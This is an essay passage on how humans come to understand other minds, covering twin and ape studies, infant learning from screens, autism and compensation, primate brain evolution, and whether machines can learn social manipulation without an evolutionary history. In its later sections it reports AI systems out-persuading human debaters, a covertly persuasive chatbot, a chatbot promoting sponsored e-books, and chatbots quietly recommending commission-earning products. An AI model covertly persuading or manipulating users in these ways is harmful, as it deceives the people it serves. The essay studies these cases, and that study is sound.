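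Heyes takes the results at age five as a sign that genes have a negligible influence on differences in mindreading. That is reasonable, but it is only weak evidence against an inherited module. Nearly everyone inherits two legs, and most people with fewer lost one to injury or illness, so the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero. Similarly, every child could inherit the same module and differ only in what they learn to do with it.

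Comparing people with apes is a better way to look for something that all humans share. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking food under moving cups. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or using a person's gaze to find a reward.

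On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% and orangutans 59%. On the social tests, children averaged 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. If humans were just more intelligent in general, the children should have outscored the chimpanzees on the physical tests too.

But the children had already spent two and a half years with people who talked to them and showed them how to do things, so they had learned some of what the tests measured. The testers were also human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Children of that age usually fail standard false-belief tasks, so their advantage was probably more in learning from and communicating with people than in reasoning about beliefs. Both Heyes and her opponents can accept that humans inherit some advantage of this kind.

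### Learning from live people and from screens

Babies sometimes fail to learn from recordings what they learn from people. At nine months, babies are becoming worse at distinguishing sounds that their own language doesn't use. In a 2003 study, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had Mandarin speakers read to and play with American babies of that age in 12 sessions of about 25 minutes. Afterwards, these babies could distinguish two similar Mandarin consonants better than babies who had the same sessions in English, and about as well as babies in Taiwan. Other babies, who saw the same speakers on video or heard only the sound, showed no sign of learning.

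A lack of information in the recordings may not explain the result, because the babies mainly needed to hear the two consonants to distinguish them, and the recordings contained both. A live speaker can also look at what the baby is looking at and name it, but this helps the baby connect words with things.

The babies may instead have lacked a reason to pay attention. Kuhl and colleagues found that the babies paid less attention to the recordings than to live speakers. Heyes cites evidence that human infants are born with a tendency to enjoy events that respond to what they do, and recordings don't respond to them. Babies can learn from recorded sound in other circumstances. In 1996, Jenny Saffran and colleagues played eight-month-olds two minutes of artificial speech with no pauses, and the babies learned which syllables regularly went together.

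In a later study, published in 2018, Kuhl tested whether company could help. Nine-month-olds, either alone or with another baby, used a touchscreen that played clips of Mandarin speakers. Recordings of brain activity showed stronger signs of learning in the babies who had company. The other baby knew no Mandarin and so couldn't have supplied anything missing from the clips, which favours the explanation based on motivation. However, the study included only a few dozen babies.

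Toddlers can learn from a screen if the person on it responds to them. Sarah Roseberry and colleagues reported in 2014 that two-year-olds learned new verbs as well from a video call as from someone in the room, but not from a recording of a call with another child. The recording contained the same kind of teaching, but its questions and pauses didn't fit what the child watching was doing. A well-timed reply can hold a child's attention and show the child what a word refers to, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

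Learning consonants and verbs is also very different from learning to understand people. The evidence that recorded stories improve mindreading is weak. Heyes cites a 2013 experiment in which adults did better on mindreading tests after reading literary fiction, but a large replication project failed to reproduce the effect in 2018.

### Other routes to the same performance

In 1985, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Uta Frith gave 20 autistic children a false-belief task acted out with dolls. Sixteen of them wrongly pointed to the object's real location, while most children with Down's syndrome answered correctly. This looked like evidence of a mental module for understanding other people's beliefs, which autism damages but general learning difficulties don't.

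The evidence that autistic people lack a theory of mind has become weaker. In every study that tested this, some autistic children passed, and *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) reports that children with language impairments, cerebral palsy and several other conditions often fail too. Zimmer notes that autistic children sometimes needed greater verbal ability than other children to pass. This could mean that they use language to work out what others grasp in another way.

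Many autistic adults do as well as other people on tests where they explain what characters think or intend, yet find everyday social life very difficult. One explanation is compensation, which means reaching the right answer in a different and usually more deliberate way. For example, someone might learn the rule that people who keep looking at the door want to leave, and apply it without immediately sensing what the person wants.

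Lucy Livingston and colleagues looked for compensation in a 2019 study of 136 autistic adolescents. Some had good social skills in a face-to-face assessment despite doing poorly on a theory-of-mind test. Compared with adolescents who did poorly on both, they had higher IQs and better executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control their behaviour. They also reported more anxiety. These findings fit the idea that people can partly replace intuition with reasoning, and that doing so can make them more anxious, but they can't show that intelligence produced the better social skills.

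Such rules are less useful when a conversation moves quickly or changes unexpectedly. Zimmer cites research suggesting that compensation may not be flexible enough for complex interaction, and that autistic people often need more time to predict what someone will do. Part of the difficulty may also come from a mismatch between two people who communicate differently, rather than from one person's lack of ability.

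Some psychologists have concluded that autistic adults can reason about beliefs when asked but don't do so spontaneously. In one experiment, they were less likely than other adults to look in advance at where someone with a false belief would search. But that experiment used a version of the method that later failed with toddlers, and other studies of spontaneous mindreading found no difference. In another experiment, once autistic adults had seen how the scene ended, they behaved like everyone else on later trials. They may therefore learn quickly from watching what people do, at least in a simple scene that repeats.

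### What people inherit and what they learn

People seem to inherit a strong interest in others and an unusual ability to learn from them. The evidence for this is much better than the evidence for an inherited understanding of beliefs, which relies heavily on infant studies that other researchers couldn't reproduce. Supporters of an inherited module for understanding beliefs can reply that it needs conversation before it starts to work, and these results don't rule that out. But if the module does little without years of conversation, their theory makes many of the same predictions as the theory that people learn to understand beliefs through cultural teaching.

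Language is the best-supported source of reasoning about false beliefs, because children improved when researchers trained them with it and Nicaraguan signers improved as their language grew. Language is probably not enough by itself, because many of the unschooled Spanish speakers failed false-belief tests. People can also do a lot without this kind of reasoning, since the deaf adults who failed every false-belief test still worked, made friends and got along with their families.

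The contribution of live interaction is harder to determine. Decades of dealing with people without a shared language hadn't taught the same deaf adults to predict what someone with a false belief would do. For babies, a live person may matter largely because a recording doesn't hold their attention. Persuasion and deception could depend more on practice than false-belief tasks do, but none of these studies measured how well anyone persuades or deceives. To separate language from interaction completely, psychologists would need to study someone who had plenty of language but had never dealt with another person. No such person exists, which is one reason some psychologists have started testing language models.

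## Whether evolution's role limits what AI can learn

Some people who doubt that machines can learn to manipulate base their argument on human evolution. In a 2015 discussion of *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, Mark Friedenbach's farewell post on a forum where AI is a major topic, one participant called humans "insanely optimized for social intelligence" and thought this would be hard to replicate in machines. On this view, an AI might speed up medical research but fail to understand social conventions and human thinking in general. Another participant agreed and complained that people who worry about AI wrongly assume it would develop a theory of mind after a little contact with humans.

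The argument has three premises:

1. Human social skill rests on faculties that natural selection built for dealing with other people.
2. No learner can get from data alone what selection took so long to build.
3. AI systems have neither these faculties nor the evolutionary history that produced them.

If all three premises are true, AI systems should be socially inept even if they are brilliant at other things. But AI systems have out-persuaded champion debaters in text conversations about politics, so either a premise is false or the argument applies only to some social skills. The argument could still hold for kinds of influence that nobody has tested, such as winning someone's trust in person over several months.

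### Why primates became clever

Nicholas Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, asked why apes are so clever. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where they had plenty of food, few predators and not much to do. Yet apes can solve difficult reasoning problems in laboratories. Humphrey doubted that apes needed this ability to get food, because they learn techniques such as fishing for termites by trial and error or by copying each other.

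Humphrey proposed that apes need their intelligence to deal with other apes. An ape benefits if its group holds together, but also if it outmanoeuvres the other members. It has to predict how they will respond to its behaviour, using ambiguous evidence that changes partly because of its own actions. Humphrey compared this to chess, in which a player thinks ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies. An ape's rivals belong to its breeding population, so an inherited talent for outwitting them will spread and leave later generations with cleverer rivals. Humphrey called this an evolutionary ratchet. He acknowledged that Alison Jolly had anticipated parts of his argument in a 1966 paper on lemurs.

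Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the competitive side of this idea under the name "Machiavellian intelligence". They asked primate researchers for examples of tactical deception and compiled them into a catalogue. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* recounts a well-known case in which a chimpanzee heard a challenger approaching from behind and got rid of its fearful grin before turning round.

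Robin Dunbar's "social brain" hypothesis made the idea easier to test. In 1992, Dunbar compared 38 primate genera and found that those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. The neocortex is involved in learning and memory. Its relative size was not related to the share of fruit in the primates' diet.

Later studies with more species have been less favourable to the social brain hypothesis. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared more than 140 primate species. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size, and group size and mating system did not explain any of the remaining variation. Fruit is harder to find than leaves and supplies more of the energy that a large brain needs. DeCasien's account of the work, *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate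 brain size*, describes two earlier studies that were both presented as support for the social brain hypothesis, although one found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other in species where several males and females live together.

Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, used a method that allows for the time a species takes to adapt to a new way of life. Across 128 species, those with more complex social systems tended to have larger brains, and leaf-eaters tended to have smaller ones. Together with group size, these factors explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Group size, Dunbar's original measure, had a slightly negative effect. Leaf-eaters may have smaller brains because digesting leaves takes a lot of energy, not because finding leaves takes little thought.

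Social competition was therefore probably one of several causes of large brains, and it may have worked together with diet. Diana Fleischman, an evolutionary psychologist, argues in Nautilus that rich foods such as fruit and meat gave animals more to compete over and supplied the energy for scheming.

Brain size is weak evidence about the premise. A brain that grew larger for finding fruit could later be useful for deceiving rivals, and selection could change social behaviour without enlarging the brain. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested skills directly in 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on a social task but not on a non-social one. This is what one would expect if selection had improved social skill in particular, though six species is a very small sample.

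Humphrey's theory also poses a problem for the forum argument. He thought that essentially the same intelligence that evolved for social life later produced philosophy and science. If so, a machine that is brilliant at science may already have much of what it needs to reason about people. But an ability that humans extended from people to physics might not extend as easily from physics to people. Humphrey also thought that human reasoning still shows its social origins, as when people try to bargain with the weather through prayer, or a gambler keeps betting on red as if the roulette wheel will eventually give in. A machine may not have this bias towards treating everything as a person.

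The research on children suggests that people inherit an interest in others and a talent for learning from them, more than a ready-made understanding of minds. The premise about evolved faculties is therefore true in a weak form, and the argument depends on whether a learner can understand people without inheriting that interest and talent.

### Whether data can replace selection

Humphrey compared social plotting to chess and thought that accumulated knowledge was not enough for either. That comparison now counts against him, because the models that Zhang and colleagues trained only on recorded games learned to play better than the people in the recordings. But unlike a chess player, who can see the whole board, a persuader can't see what the other person is thinking.

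A model can also skip much of the process of selection, because its training data comes from people whose minds selection has already shaped. Suppose people evolved to feel obliged to return favours. That feeling may have taken thousands of generations to spread, but a model only has to learn that people who accept a free sample are more likely to buy something. It can learn this without knowing why. Such patterns become less reliable when conditions change, so a model that knows how people usually respond to favours may be wrong about how they respond to favours from a machine.

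Human vision and language also depend on evolved faculties, yet machines have learned to recognise objects and write fluently from recorded data. Data can therefore replace selection for some skills, but not necessarily for all of them. A photograph of a cat contains most of what a model needs to recognise cats, whereas a transcript of an argument may not show whether anyone changed their mind.

How long a skill took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated at least six million years (about 250,000 human generations) ago. Selection works only through how many descendants each individual leaves, which also depends on disease, weather and luck, so a social skill that gives a slight advantage can take a very long time to spread. Training a model is also a long search, but the feedback is far more precise because the model's prediction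 of every token in the training text is scored.

However, evolution favoured ancestors who got results from other people, while pretraining rewards accurate prediction. Someone who thinks that social skill takes practice could argue that people inherit some of the benefits of their ancestors' practice. A model gets these benefits only indirectly, through records of how people behave.

The human genome also limits how much information people can inherit. It has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. Most of that is shared with chimpanzees and has nothing to do with social skill. The ten trillion tokens used to train a large model hold tens of thousands of times as much. Genes therefore can't contain detailed knowledge about people, and humans must learn most of what they know about each other. But a few genetic instructions could still matter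 a lot if they determine what a baby pays attention to and enjoys.

The best reply in defense of the evolutionary argument is that people learn from far less data than AI models do. By age 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. A model trained on ten trillion tokens gets roughly 100,000 times as much text. This comparison overstates the gap, because children also learn from what they see and touch and from how people respond to them. Even so, inherited dispositions probably help children learn quickly.

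A developer can make up for slower learning with more data only where the data exists. The internet has millions of arguments between strangers, but there are few complete records of frauds that took months. Learning quickly also helps within a single conversation, when a persuader must judge a stranger from a few remarks. Evolution might give people their greatest advantage there. But personal information has added little to models' success in political arguments, so judging strangers well may not help much with that kind of persuasion.

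### Copying behaviour without the drives behind it

Another reply is that models copy what people do without having the drives behind it. In an online discussion about raising an AI like a child, one participant pointed out that children play with each other because they want to, not because their surroundings force them to. Suppose someone trained a system to predict a video of family life. It would learn to finish the mother's sentence when she began "How are". It might also learn to say "I'm hungry" when people in the video usually say it, but not because it needed anything.

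A model that only copies people will likewise give compliments when people usually do, whether or not a compliment would help it get something. But a model can get an aim from an instruction or from reinforcement learning, without an evolved drive. For example, the chatbot that promoted sponsored e-books did not need to want money to sell them.

Social drives also lead children to seek company and to try again after a quarrel, which gives them practice. A model doesn't seek out people to learn from, but its developers can choose its training data and arrange practice for it. The lack of these drives is therefore a serious handicap only if the skill requires practice that developers can't easily provide.

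Some human drives make manipulation less likely. Humphrey thought that social animals are less selfish than chess players because they sympathise with each other, meaning they partly adopt each other's goals. A person may abandon a fraud out of pity for the victim. A machine without sympathy would lack that reason to stop, although its training might give it others.

### Predicting others by consulting oneself

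Another version of the evolutionary argument relies on the similarity between human minds. According to the simulation account of mindreading, car sellers can predict how a customer will take the news of an old accident by imagining hearing it themselves. This works because seller and customer have similar brains, bodies and worries. A machine that has never worried about money or safety can't use itself as a model of the customer.

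But people can influence animals whose minds are very different from theirs. Hunters who lure ducks with imitation calls need to know what a duck does when it hears the call, not how the duck feels. Fleischman mentions a more extreme case, the cordyceps fungus, which makes infected ants climb to a high place where its spores will spread. The fungus has no mind, so manipulation doesn't always require understanding. However, the fungus evolved through countless infections that succeeded or failed, so it isn't evidence that a system can learn manipulation from records.

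People can also misjudge others by consulting their own reactions. A wealthy seller may not realise how much a repair bill would frighten a customer. Fleischman suggests that selection favoured people who don't fully know their own motives, because rivals find them harder to predict. This is speculative, but if true, people's own minds are a less reliable guide to other people than the simulation account implies.

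Language models may also be able to simulate people, by learning from recorded behaviour rather than by having a similar brain. A model that has learned to continue sales transcripts can write the customer's likely reply to each of several offers, and then use those replies to choose an offer.

So far, such stand-ins have tended to be too agreeable or too moderate in their reactions. Having a similar mind probably helps most with understanding feelings that people seldom describe or show. A model has much more to learn from when people write about their feelings at length, as they do with jealousy, embarrassment and feelings about money.

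### Psychopathy as a counterexample

Psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves little guilt or empathy and often manipulative and reckless behaviour, seems to show that a manipulator can exploit emotions without sharing them. The Next Web's *What can psychopaths teach us about AI?* (2019) calls all AI agents "artificial psychopaths" because they lack the full range of human emotion, but that reasoning would apply to any machine without emotions. Predicting emotions and having them are different abilities. Andrew Ortony and colleagues, who study how to describe emotions in a form that computers can use, wrote in 2022 that a system using such descriptions should predict and explain people's emotions, not have emotions of its own.

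Psychopathy is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The standard checklist for assessing it includes manipulativeness and superficial charm, so we should expect people with high scores to be manipulative. The checklist measures how people tend to behave, not how often they succeed at manipulating others. Much of the research involves prisoners, and some studies have found abnormalities in the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and making decisions. Someone who plans badly may lie constantly without being able to keep up a long deception.

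People with psychopathy also have human brains, grew up among other people, and feel emotions such as anger and desire. They may even be able to simulate other people's feelings when they try. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders while they watched videos of hands touching affectionately or causing pain. The offenders showed weaker responses than other people in brain regions involved in feeling such things oneself. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, much of the difference disappeared.

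Psychopathy therefore supports the claim that a manipulator doesn't have to care about the victim or spontaneously share the victim's feelings. But psychopaths have human minds, so psychopathy doesn't show that something without one could manipulate people. The persuasion experiments with language models are much better evidence for that.

### Evolved defences

If people evolved by trying to outwit each other, they should have become harder to fool as well as better at fooling others, though supporters of the evolutionary argument seldom mention this. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described animal communication as an arms race of this kind, in which signalers evolve to influence others for their own benefit and receivers evolve to respond in ways that benefit themselves. According to *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* (Moser, Buckner and colleagues, 2023),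 these opposing pressures keep most communication within a species honest.

Evolved defences don't stop all deception, because it can be worth believing a signal that is usually false. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* applies this reasoning to wild capuchin monkeys, which sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator. Suppose that ignoring a real alarm costs a monkey 100 units of fitness on average, and fleeing from a false one costs 1. If *p* is the share of calls that are real, the monkey should flee whenever

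$$100\,p > 1 \times (1 - p), \quad \text{that is, } p > \tfrac{1}{101}$$

The monkey does better by fleeing even if 98% of calls are false. A fraudster can exploit the same calculation with a message that someone is emptying the recipient's bank account. The recipient may think the message is probably false and still respond, because checking seems easy and ignoring a real warning could lose them a lot of money. Evolved caution may therefore protect people badly against an urgent lie about money, even if it protects them well against a dull lie about politics.

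Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in 2010 that people have a set of abilities, which they called "epistemic vigilance", for judging whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning and whether a claim fits what they already believe. Without some such protection, listening to others would be too risky to be worthwhile. Other psychologists emphasise how trusting people are. *An Examination of the Motives for Attributing and Interpreting Deception* describes a "truth bias", a tendency to believe what others say by default. The two views are compatible if people usually start by trusting others and become suspicious when something seems wrong, which would be sensible when most communication is honest.

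The experiments with chatbots give mixed support to the idea that people have strong defences against manipulation. Most of the effect of political persuasion faded within months, and people who used the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them. But people in the contest between AI and human experts could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

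If evolved defences cap persuasion, they should limit people and machines alike, however the persuader acquired its skill. In text conversations, AI has outperformed the best human persuaders, so any such cap must be higher than the level they reached. AI's lead over the coached debaters depended on long, fast replies, which suggests that people's defences are weaker against a large volume of information than against the amount another person could produce.

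Evolved defences may also depend on cues that are less informative about machines. A colleague who has been honest for ten years will probably be honest tomorrow, because people's characters change slowly. But a company can change a chatbot's instructions overnight without changing its name or manner. Someone who trusts the chatbot after months of help with tax forms may not notice that it has started recommending products that earn the company a commission.

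Natural selection is far too slow to adapt people to chatbots, but people can learn new suspicions in a few years, as many have with spam email. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* uses a mathematical model to show that deception and cooperation can persist together if deception becomes less effective as it becomes more common. Something similar could happen with AI if people who have met many manipulative chatbots become harder to manipulate. They might also stop believing chatbots that give honest advice.
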